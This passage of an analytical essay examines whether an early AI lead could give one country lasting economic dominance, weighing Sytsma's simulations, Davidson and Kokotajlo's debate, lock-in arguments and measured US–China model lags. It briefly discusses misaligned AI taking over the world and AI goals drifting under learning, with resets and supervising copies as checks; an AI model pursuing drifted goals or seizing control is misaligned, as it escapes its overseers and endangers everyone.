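One of Sytsma's illustrative cases, "stable gap", sets λx, λz and λh to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05, and assumes that hardware is binding. The left side of the condition is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 and the right side is −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015, so the lead does not run away. The hardware gap settles at half the technology gap. Each year it adds back 10% of the technology gap, while imitation removes 15%.

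But solving the equations for this case gives a decline in the lead of only about 2% a year, so it would take around 30 years to halve. To a follower, that might not be much better than a lead that never shrank. The result also depends on the leader being short of hardware, a shortage it has every reason to end. With plentiful hardware, the relevant comparison is between βρ = 0.08 and λxλz = 0.0225, and the same lead would keep growing.

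The "development flywheel" case has faster imitation, with all three λs at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. Despite the name, the lead grows through hardware reinvestment, because hardware soon becomes the binding constraint. The condition for a runaway lead is met, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is greater than −0.2 × (−0.2 + 0.1) = 0.02, and the logarithm of the lead doubles about every four and a half years.

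Sytsma built the flywheel case to show that a lead can run away without an intelligence explosion, and it does, but only under demanding assumptions. The values of μ range from 0.003, which reflects worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 (a few tenths of a percent of world output), to 0.1, which represents something like a wartime mobilisation for AI. The flywheel case converges at μ = 0.003 and needs a μ of about 0.036 to diverge. Investment might reach that level soon. Sytsma cites Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI investment would rise towards $1 trillion a year by 2027, which would be a few percent of GDP for a large economy. Learning from deployment must also be nearly as strong as the model allows, and Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for estimating β.

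### What 4,000 simulated rivalries found

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew 4,000 sets of values at random from the ranges in the table and simulated each pair of blocs for 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly.

The blocs converged in about 20% of runs, however long the head start lasted. The income gap reached 100-fold within 20 years in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow capital, and in 62% of runs with a two-year head start and fast capital. Of the runs that reached this gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, and these took about ten years on average to get there. With a 100-fold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower earned in ten.

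These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in 62.5% of draws. A positive λx means that technology reinforces itself, and in this model every such draw diverges. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached the 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 reached it, or about 5%. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that λx is positive would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20%. At one in 20, it would be about 9%. The estimate depends almost entirely on λx, which is one of the hardest values to estimate.

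The upper limit of 0.5 for λx comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from estimates by Eth and Davidson that AI software currently improves about fourfold a year and that automating AI research could speed this up by a factor of three to six. Sytsma uses a factor of four and assumes that only the leader has automated research, that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after rivals copy the leader. This gives 0.53 a year. But that figure seems to be the speed at which the gap would grow, whereas the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap. The two agree only when Δx is 1, which is a 2.7-fold lead. The gap grows more slowly in the model than in the estimate when the lead is smaller than this, and faster when it is larger, with no limit on how much faster. If λx stayed at 0.5 for 20 years, a 28% lead in technology would turn into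 a ratio with more than 2,000 digits.

Nothing real grows like that. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a runaway lead would level off at a very large but finite size. The model also keeps every λ, β and μ constant for 20 years. It assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and does what its operators intend, and it leaves out alliances. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption about workers and finds that this changes the size and timing of the divergence more than whether it can happen.

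A lead can also keep widening but stay small. Between 16% and 38% of runs diverged but missed the 100-fold mark, and their average income gap after 20 years was 1.3-fold. By comparison, income per person is about $52,000 in the United States and $19,000 in China, according to a chart in Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world. That is a 2.7-fold gap, and the United States doesn't dominate China. The diverging runs below the 100-fold mark still count as a decisive economic advantage under the definition, but such a small gap would be a strange reason for a government to go to war.

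### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also simulates a follower that responds late. When the leader's income reaches five times the follower's, the follower begins "full-stack denial", such as tight controls on advanced chips combined with restrictions on the leader's supply chains, and continues until year 20. These simulations cover only runs that would otherwise have reached the 100-fold gap.

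| Strength of denial | Gap averted, with an intelligence explosion | Average delay if not averted | Gap averted, without one | Average delay if not averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |

A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets does much worse. Even its strong version prevents the 100-fold gap in only 0.8% of explosion cases and 19.3% of the others.

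The explosion results depend heavily on how much Sytsma assumes denial can do. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can bring λx below zero only if λx started under 0.06, which is true of 12% of the positive values Sytsma draws from. Medium and weak denial lower λx by 0.04 and 0.02, which would be enough for 8% and 4% of those values. The shares of explosions averted are close to these figures, at 11.5%, 6.2% and 3.0%. The simulation therefore gives little independent evidence that intelligence explosions are hard to stop. A policy that halved λx might do much better, and one that only annoyed the leader might do nothing. The figures for the other cases rest on only about 80 runs, which is a different weakness.

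Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. In explosion cases, even strong denial that starts early averts the 100-fold gap only about 25% of the time, and the success rate falls quickly as the follower waits. In the other cases, a follower can wait until the leader is five times as rich and still usually succeed if it responds strongly. So Window holds mainly in the cases where even early action would usually fail.

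All this assumes that the follower can impose denial. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could do so only if it or its allies supplied something the leader couldn't easily replace. Sytsma doesn't model sabotage or war, and says explicitly that the report is not advice to intervene.

The model also does not establish Permanence. Sytsma calls falling behind in such a regime "essentially permanent" in the preface, but writes in the conclusion that the outcome need not be "absorbing or permanent" and that regimes can shift. The conclusion is more reliable, since a 20-year simulation with fixed parameters provides little evidence about year 60. Sytsma also denies that a decisive economic advantage lets the leader compel others by force, and leaves open whether wealth on this scale would turn into political or military power.

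### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's essay, Tom Davidson suggests that economic growth alone could have a similar effect. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the richer one stays ahead by the same ratio. But Davidson thinks AGI could make growth *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger, because a country could spend its output on AI and robots whose labour produces more output. The richer country would then grow faster, and its lead would widen.

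He illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly output raises the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.03 and two countries start with outputs of 1 and 0.8, so the larger is 25% ahead. After 30 years their outputs are 10 and about 2.9, and after 33 years they are 100 and about 3.8. The gap widens this much even though neither country has done anything to the other. The formula gives infinite output for the larger country shortly afterwards, so it can describe only a phase of growth that some physical limit eventually ends.

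Davidson admits that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. He thinks output would have to double every couple of years or faster for one country to end up with nearly all the world's output. He also considers several objections, each of which adds a condition for that outcome.

If the other countries trade freely with each other, they grow as a bloc, and a country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow them. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader or its bloc needs more than half of world output. The United States has about 25% alone, and already has more than half together with its allies. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

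No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would lose a great deal of output if it suddenly had to recreate the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept such a loss, because if everyone's output fell to a third, the leader's share would stay the same, and with output doubling every year the loss would be short-lived. The leader could also cut ties with other countries gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms of trade.

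The objection Davidson finds most convincing is diffusion, the spread of AI to other countries. AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would want to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, whose machines would then make the new robots in Germany. For the United States to outgrow Germany, its government would have to forbid many of these sales, even though they made Americans richer, and stop rivals from learning from American products. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort. He can imagine it happening after a coup by a small group, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip controls to keep AGI from authoritarian states.

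Members of a group might also refuse to try to outgrow the rest if they foresee that some of them could be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a single country, whose government can prevent a breakaway, or an alliance with a strong common ideology.

The trade and diffusion conditions make it less clear that the lead would widen *by itself*. The leader would have to keep refusing profitable trade for years. The follower would see this happening, so the two sides could bargain over it.

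Davidson doesn't think the economic lead would last on its own, either. The leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and others would catch up unless it had already taken most of the solar system's resources. The lead also wouldn't amount to dominance over a rival that kept its nuclear deterrent. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and that the United States dominates neither. Davidson replied that a lead as large as the one he had in mind would probably, at some point, bring the technology to remove a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

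### How small a head start would be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates how much diffusion would help rivals catch up. He argues that leaks, spying and copying happen at human speed. If the leader's research and industry ran at 100 times the normal pace, its rivals would still need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because the secrets would be held by AI systems in a data centre instead of human employees. He estimates that six months at 100 times the normal pace is like a military lead of 50 years.

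Davidson replied that if AI can design products 100 times faster, it should be able to copy them 100 times faster too. That holds only if the follower has comparable AI, and much of the disagreement was about whether it would. Davidson was imagining a Germany that could buy American AI or use slightly worse Chinese systems, while Kokotajlo was imagining a period when only one country had superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, when research is 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse than the best human researchers.

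Davidson then estimated that a six-month lead in an explosion of that kind could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and agreed that Germany's copying could plausibly be too slow. But he expects the explosion in software to slow down eventually, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories takes many more years, the followers would have time to catch up.

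The debate therefore turned to how fast machines could build more machines. Davidson's essay considers the extreme case of a single company outgrowing the rest of the world. If the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and everyone else has $400 trillion, it needs nine doublings to overtake them. That takes nine months if its capital doubles every month, but nine years if it doubles every year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI. At that slower rate, a lead of months would be far too short. He later decided that the doubling time at the end of the software explosion was more relevant and raised his estimate of the company's chances, but he would still bet against it.

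Kokotajlo expects the two explosions to overlap, so the leader would control more than half of the capital that mattered before anyone caught up. He thinks even Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He withdrew one version of this example because the United States, with more than ten times Israel's computing power, would probably catch up quickly. In the version he kept, he assumes that the United States needs another six months.

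Even he doesn't think economic growth would be enough for permanent dominance. He says the leader would at some point have to use its advantage to conquer territory or expand into space, or the rest of the world would eventually catch up. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might sabotage its rivals' AI and so keep its monopoly for years. That is quite plausible, but then the lead would last because of sabotage, and the follower would have much more to fear than a rival's growth.

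### Whether AI research is compounding

Both Sytsma's main route and Kokotajlo's scenario depend on AI speeding up AI research substantially, which it probably already does. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, the AI evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called this figure uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles over the coming year, but warned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the key stages of training without human help.

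A speed-up like this could still fall far short of runaway progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as the condition in which AI systems can accelerate AI progress without any growth in other inputs, such as human labour and training compute. The paper treats full automation of AI research separately, because a lab could replace all its researchers with AI and still find each new advance harder than the last. Two of its authors say in a post for METR (2026) that conflicting definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion.

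Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to yield a further 5%, which yields another 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to 20% and the process dies out. If each 10% yielded a further 11%, it would never die out. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the actual loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which in this simplified picture means that each 10% yields only another 1% or 2%. Naam says the data are poor and he could well be wrong, as earlier forecasters who underestimated AI were. METR's findings are compatible with his conclusion, because the loop could still die out even if AI made research nearly twice as fast, but they make it harder to dismiss the loop as negligible.

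Economic growth could also strengthen the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, combines an economic channel with a technological one. Higher output pays for more research, and progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Together, these effects can offset the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. An estimate that covers only what happens inside AI labs could therefore understate the loop's strength. However, economic feedback is slower than feedback through software, and a slower loop gives followers more time.

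None of this measures λx, which concerns the gap between two blocs. METR's figure is for one American company, and if AI speeds up Chinese research just as much, we can't tell from the acceleration alone who gains. If a follower copies everything exactly six months late and AI improves fourfold a year, the leader's systems are always twice as good. If an intelligence explosion raises that rate to 100-fold a year, they become ten times as good, and an observer would conclude that λx was positive. When progress later slows to 20% a year, the leader's advantage shrinks to about 10%, even though the follower is still six months behind.

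## How dominance could be kept for good

Even if Ada has a hundred pumps, she will die one day. Her children may fight over the farm, her foreman may turn against her, or a grandson may decide that the family has treated Ben's descendants badly and give back their share of the water. Countries lose dominant positions in similar ways, and a large economic lead doesn't rule any of them out. To stay dominant for good, a country would have to put down every revolt, survive each change of rulers, ensure that later rulers kept the same goals, and stop any outsider from becoming strong enough to challenge it.

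Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that with AGI, people could build institutions that pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume superintelligence, and they acknowledge that the right kind of AI might take some time to develop after AGI arrives.

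### Storing a goal and carrying it out

Written constitutions leave gaps that their founders can't fill once they are dead. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understood its founders' purposes in detail, and consult it about cases they never imagined. Copying would protect this mind from damage. If each copy of a file has a 1% chance of being corrupted, the chance that most copies are corrupted is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. If the institution keeps copies all over the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

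A stored goal achieves nothing unless someone acts on it, and human officials also care about their own safety and status. AI systems might be more single-minded if somebody solves the *alignment problem*, which is how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that nobody has solved it, but they think lock-in requires only an easier version. The AI would need only roughly human ability, and it could be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could ban competing systems. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI to rule the world. That would be terrible for the follower, but the leader would have lost control too, so it wouldn't be dominance by the leader.

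Even well-aligned AI has to learn about the world, and learning might change its goals. Engineers may find a way to keep an AI's goals separate from its other knowledge, but humans seem to store their values mixed in with habits and intuitions, and AGI could turn out the same way. An institution that feared this could reset its systems often, or start up a fresh copy of the original mind to judge hard cases. It could give several copies the same facts in different orders and compare their verdicts, and have copies that had learned little supervise those that had learned a lot. It could also keep the systems away from any argument that reliably changed their minds. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even all technological progress.

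The last step concerns outside threats to a "dominant institution", which Finnveden and colleagues assume already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of loyal AI systems and wants to stay in power. Natural disasters would hardly threaten it. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of a natural existential catastrophe this century is about 1 in 10,000. An AI civilisation also wouldn't need crops or even sunlight.

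People would be a bigger threat, but the institution could assign an AI to watch each of them. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that could probably match the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, which is more than the average American's income. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At that rate, the cost would fall to between $300 and $15,000 a year within ten years. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution might only have to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or escaping into space.

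### What used to bring governments down

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove the main causes of past instability, so the fact that no government has ever lasted anything like a million years is weak evidence about the future. The paper discusses four of these causes and doesn't claim that the list is complete.

*Foreign intervention.* Other states can invade or simply set an example. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because they saw richer and happier societies abroad. AGI wouldn't remove this cause by itself, but a world government would. The paper claims only that a world government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted one. This leaves a serious gap in the now-or-never argument, because the follower is the foreign power and presumably doesn't want a world government.

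*Ageing and death.* When a ruler dies, the successor may hold different views. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems don't age, and better medicine might stop people from ageing too. But the paper also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, indicating that the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without ageing. Ending ageing alone would therefore probably not make a regime last much longer.

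*New technology and new ways of organising society* can shift power between groups. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such upheavals would end at *technological maturity*, when people have invented every possible major technology. They might stop mattering sooner if one side were so strong that no invention could let a powerless group overtake it.

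*Internal rebellion.* Many rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. Loyal AI soldiers and police would do neither, and a crowd would have little chance without their help. This is probably the most convincing of the four answers, though anyone who could change the AI systems' instructions could still stage a coup.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the steps about storage and outside threats solid. They are less sure about alignment and changing goals, because they can't identify and rule out every way an AI's goals might shift. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years.

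They do not argue that anyone would build such an institution, and they accept that almost nobody might want one whose goals couldn't later be changed. They also think values might settle down by default, without great effort, once people stopped dying and technology stopped changing.

Whether the leader could last a million years hardly matters to a follower deciding whether to attack, because at a discount factor of 0.97, about 95% of the loss from permanent dominance falls within the first hundred years. Over a few decades, governments usually fall to rivals and coups rather than to corrupted files or supervolcanoes. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses the most confidence in parts of its argument that are largely the least relevant to the follower, and it deals with rivals mostly by assuming that the institution has none of comparable strength.

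### Other routes to a lasting outcome

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He looks for events that could easily have gone another way but whose effects would last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime. Some of the mechanisms he describes would give people more control over the future. A dominant power could give an AGI a constitution to enforce, put it in charge of the army and police, and keep the original AGI to check later versions. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Rulers might also live for ever or copy themselves, as in his example of Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

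Rulers could also design later generations, most of whom would probably be AI, to approve of the regime. A dictator would not need to spy on subjects who were certain never to rebel. And people might alter their own minds, for instance to make their faith in a religion or party unshakeable.

MacAskill's other mechanisms would reduce disruption. They include technological maturity, a world government and lasting *defence-dominance*, which means that holding territory is much easier than taking it. He thinks this could be true of star systems, in which case whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that the energy the sun gives off in minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so people could start claiming them soon after an intelligence explosion.

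Some of these mechanisms would help the follower as much as the leader. If defence became far easier than attack, a weaker state could keep its independence forever. A follower could also use AGI to entrench its own government at home, without dominating anyone. MacAskill is more interested in which values survive than in which regime does. He thinks that whether the United States or China became dominant could matter in the very long run, even if the dominant country's system of government later changed dramatically. His thesis could therefore be true even if the follower regained its independence after 30 years.

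Permanence can also come in stages. A government that is very likely to stay in power for ten years can use them to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a government has a 5% chance of falling in its first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If it halves its risk in each new period, it has about a 90% chance of never falling. If the risk stays at 5% per period, it still has about a 60% chance of lasting 10,000 years. In either case, its annual chance of falling starts at around 0.5% and then drops, so a follower that hoped to recover would have its best chance early on, while the leader was still securing its position.

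MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that the variance in the future's value, roughly how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The estimate covers every kind of lasting effect, good or bad, so it is not a one-in-three chance that one country will permanently dominate the rest.

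He also describes a mechanism that could undermine the now-or-never argument. Two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty, as long as each could verify that the other had done so. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that AI with chosen goals could solve commitment problems. AI that could hold a leader's successors to a plan of domination for a thousand years could presumably also hold them to a promise of restraint. But the follower needs a promise it can believe before power shifts, and the technology to make such a promise believable may arrive only afterwards.

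### Whether the goals would stay fixed

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of the book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson mainly objects that immortality doesn't give a ruler stable values or control of the world. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die, but it decays as programmers keep altering it. Immortal beings could also compete with one another without any of them ever winning. Hanson thinks MacAskill's case requires a single AI to quickly become more capable than all of humanity, which Hanson doubts will happen.

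In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson writes that big software projects, legal systems and empires tend to become tangled and inflexible with age. Industries with very few firms also innovate much less. A world government might likewise become inflexible and innovate less, especially without competitors to keep it efficient, though Hanson poses this as an open question.

The resets that Finnveden and colleagues propose are a partial answer to decay, because a system that returns to a tested state every night can't accumulate a century of bad repairs. Hanson's own account in *More than death, fear decay* is consistent with this. It explains that complex systems such as firms decay as they adapt, whereas enough spending can keep most cars and buildings in nearly original condition. So an institution might avoid decay by not adapting.

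But an institution can safely refuse to adapt only if it has no serious competitors. If the follower still has its own laboratories and nuclear weapons, the leader has to keep improving its AI and responding to new threats, so its systems have to keep learning. Until the leader has dealt with everyone who might force it to adapt, the lock-in argument therefore requires either AI whose goals stay fixed through a great deal of learning or supervisors that reliably notice when those goals change.

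Factions could also threaten lasting dominance. In an online comment, Finnveden suggests that most random errors in a future civilisation might split it into squabbling groups that a united enemy could easily conquer, rather than slowly corrupt its values. He sees this as a reason for any institution to use error correction, which would take few resources if it protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. Keeping extra copies of those files would do nothing about factions that existed from the start, such as an army and an AI company that each controlled some of the systems. The main uncertainty *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges about outside threats is cybersecurity, because a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to hacks that a divided one would survive.

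### Whether rulers would bind their successors

Some rulers would surely like to control the long-term future, and Finnveden and colleagues note that several past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence. They also suggest a less sinister motive. If AI speeds up social and technological change enormously, human rulers might live through centuries' worth of upheaval in one lifetime. They might then have to make society unusually stable just to survive, and making it more stable still could take little extra effort. MacAskill points out that a well-meaning government might also think it reckless to leave its successors free, in case they turned out to be fascists.

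On the other hand, rulers who bind their successors usually also limit what they themselves can change later. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against fixing today's ideals for ever, because they are only our best guesses and locking them in risks making our errors permanent. A government that agreed with him might build institutions that could be changed only by, say, a democratic vote. The follower's subordination would then last only as long as the leader's voters wanted it to, so the reversal rate might be low but wouldn't be zero. A dictator who kept a personal power to override the system would have a similar problem, because someone could steal that power.

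Permanent dominance could also result from an attempt to prevent it. Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to stop others from locking in bad values could itself lock in values for everyone. A leader could shut down its rivals' AI programmes because it sincerely feared what they would do, and keep them shut for the same reason long after no rival could challenge it.

### Karnofsky's weak point

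Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in human history, partly because its outcomes might be locked in for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and describes his earlier discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

He does think advanced technology could remove most of what has kept societies changing. Finnveden and colleagues list many of the same causes of change, and he adds that governments now trying to improve things might stop once there was little left to improve. But he sees no particular reason why technology would end competition between societies. A government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad, and he notes that the critique on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, emphasised this.

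Karnofsky replies that competition might end anyway. Whoever first automated science might turn a head start of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries' progress, and take over. Or the major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree to leave each other alone, or settlements in space might be too hard to attack. Only the takeover would leave the follower permanently subordinate, since in the other two cases it would keep whatever it had. And the takeover depends on the same claim about very fast progress that Kokotajlo and Davidson disputed. The premises of the now-or-never argument are therefore not independent, because someone who doubts that an AI lead would grow explosively has less reason to believe Lead and much less reason to believe Permanence.

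Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that decides against it this century can still choose it in the next, whereas a few years under a government that wants it might be irreversible. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. These are reasons to think that somebody's arrangements will last in the end, but not that they will be those of today's leader. If lock-in came in 300 years, the country that achieved it might be today's follower, or one that doesn't exist yet.

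### Feasible, likely and believed

*AGI and Lock-in* is about what is technically feasible, and feasible things often don't happen. Suppose a leader has already gained uncontested dominance, and someone thinks there is a 60% chance that it could lock in its position, a 30% chance that its rulers would choose to if they could, and a 50% chance that they would then succeed without a coup or a disastrous mistake. These made-up figures give only a 9% chance of permanent dominance, even though this person thinks lock-in is probably feasible.

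Yet 9% may be enough to affect a decision, since a 10% chance of permanence raised the follower's expected loss by about two thirds in the earlier example. The argument for acting early to prevent dominance requires only that the follower believes permanence is a serious possibility, and its estimate could be far too high or too low.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion were fast, sustained and concentrated enough, and says that nobody yet knows whether it would be. Other countries might prevent such a government by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make advanced chips until they got access to the AI. The note adds that the prospect of a world government makes countries outside the project more likely to steal the AI's *weights* (the numbers that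 make up a trained model), cut corners on safety or launch physical strikes. They might do so even if a permanent world government turned out to be impossible.

A country that is behind in AI can't test whether lock-in is feasible, so it has to rely partly on what people in the leading country write, which is easy to misread. Anthropic wants to "lock in" a lead of one or two years, while Forethought uses the term for periods of millions of years. MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI enforces institutions based on the liberal ideals of the country's founders, those founders will have steered the long-term future. He offers this to illustrate how values might last, but an official in Beijing could reasonably read it as a description of permanent American rule.

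## What could erode an AI lead

The same official could also find good reasons to think an American lead would matter little. AI has spread quickly between countries so far, China has nuclear weapons, and strong armies often fail to achieve what their governments want. But these reasons don't all bear on the same premise. Anything that keeps the leader from becoming dominant is a reason to doubt Dominance, but the follower can't infer from it how long dominance would last if it came about anyway.

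### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. In May 2026 it used the index to compare the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with the best models of any kind. For each day since the start of the year, it found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher. Epoch AI also describes the gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same gap can therefore look like four months or about twice that, even on a single index, depending on how it is measured.

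The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models roughly measures how far China is behind the United States. Other countries need not be any further behind, because a German or Brazilian company with enough computers can run the same open-weight models.

Hacking ability is probably more relevant to dominance than an average over many subjects. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best American models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as an American model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for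 open-weight models from 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. However, two American models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them. In October, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on famous public tests, which makes it look better than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although the private tests used for comparison may be a little unfair to Chinese models because testers often run those models through outside providers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation included two tests that developers hadn't been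 able to train on in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

How large an AI lead appears depends on the test. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best public American models at coding the visible parts of websites. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes how British and American government testers then found it far behind the leading US models at turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI, the American tester, cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from a single test with 41 tasks.

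Most of these estimates are between four and eight months, but nobody has worked out how many months would amount to dominance. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer.

### How followers catch up

Chinese developers have stayed this close with much less computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American computing advantage at roughly 16 to 1. Talent explains some of China's success. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work.

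Imitation probably explains more. In *distillation*, a developer puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the US advantage in computing would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. This is a second-hand account of a single estimate, and several Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation. If the estimate is right, ending distillation completely would about double the American lead, to a little over a year.

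Theft could be even quicker, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. A spy who stole the leader's weights would give the follower everything the model could do, provided the follower had enough chips to run it. Karl Mueller suggests in the Perry World House volume that China's leaders might be content to reach AGI after the Americans, taking what they could through espionage and then putting it to better use.

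Researchers also take secrets with them when they change jobs. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, suspects that frequent job changes are largely why AI labs have similar abilities. Some knowledge is already public because researchers publish papers and companies release open-weight models. Companies can never withdraw those models, as AISI points out, so followers will keep what they have already downloaded, whatever the leader does next.

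The leader can interfere with most of these channels. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and that American labs had improved their defences against distillation. It said Chinese models, then three to six months behind, might fall about nine months behind. But Davidson pointed out that controls like these also make the leader give up profitable trade.

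Even if followers stay six months behind, the leader's advantage could grow if AI progress speeds up. In the earlier example of a follower that copies everything six months late, faster progress turned a twofold advantage into a tenfold one. The lags measured in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how a follower would fare in an intelligence explosion.

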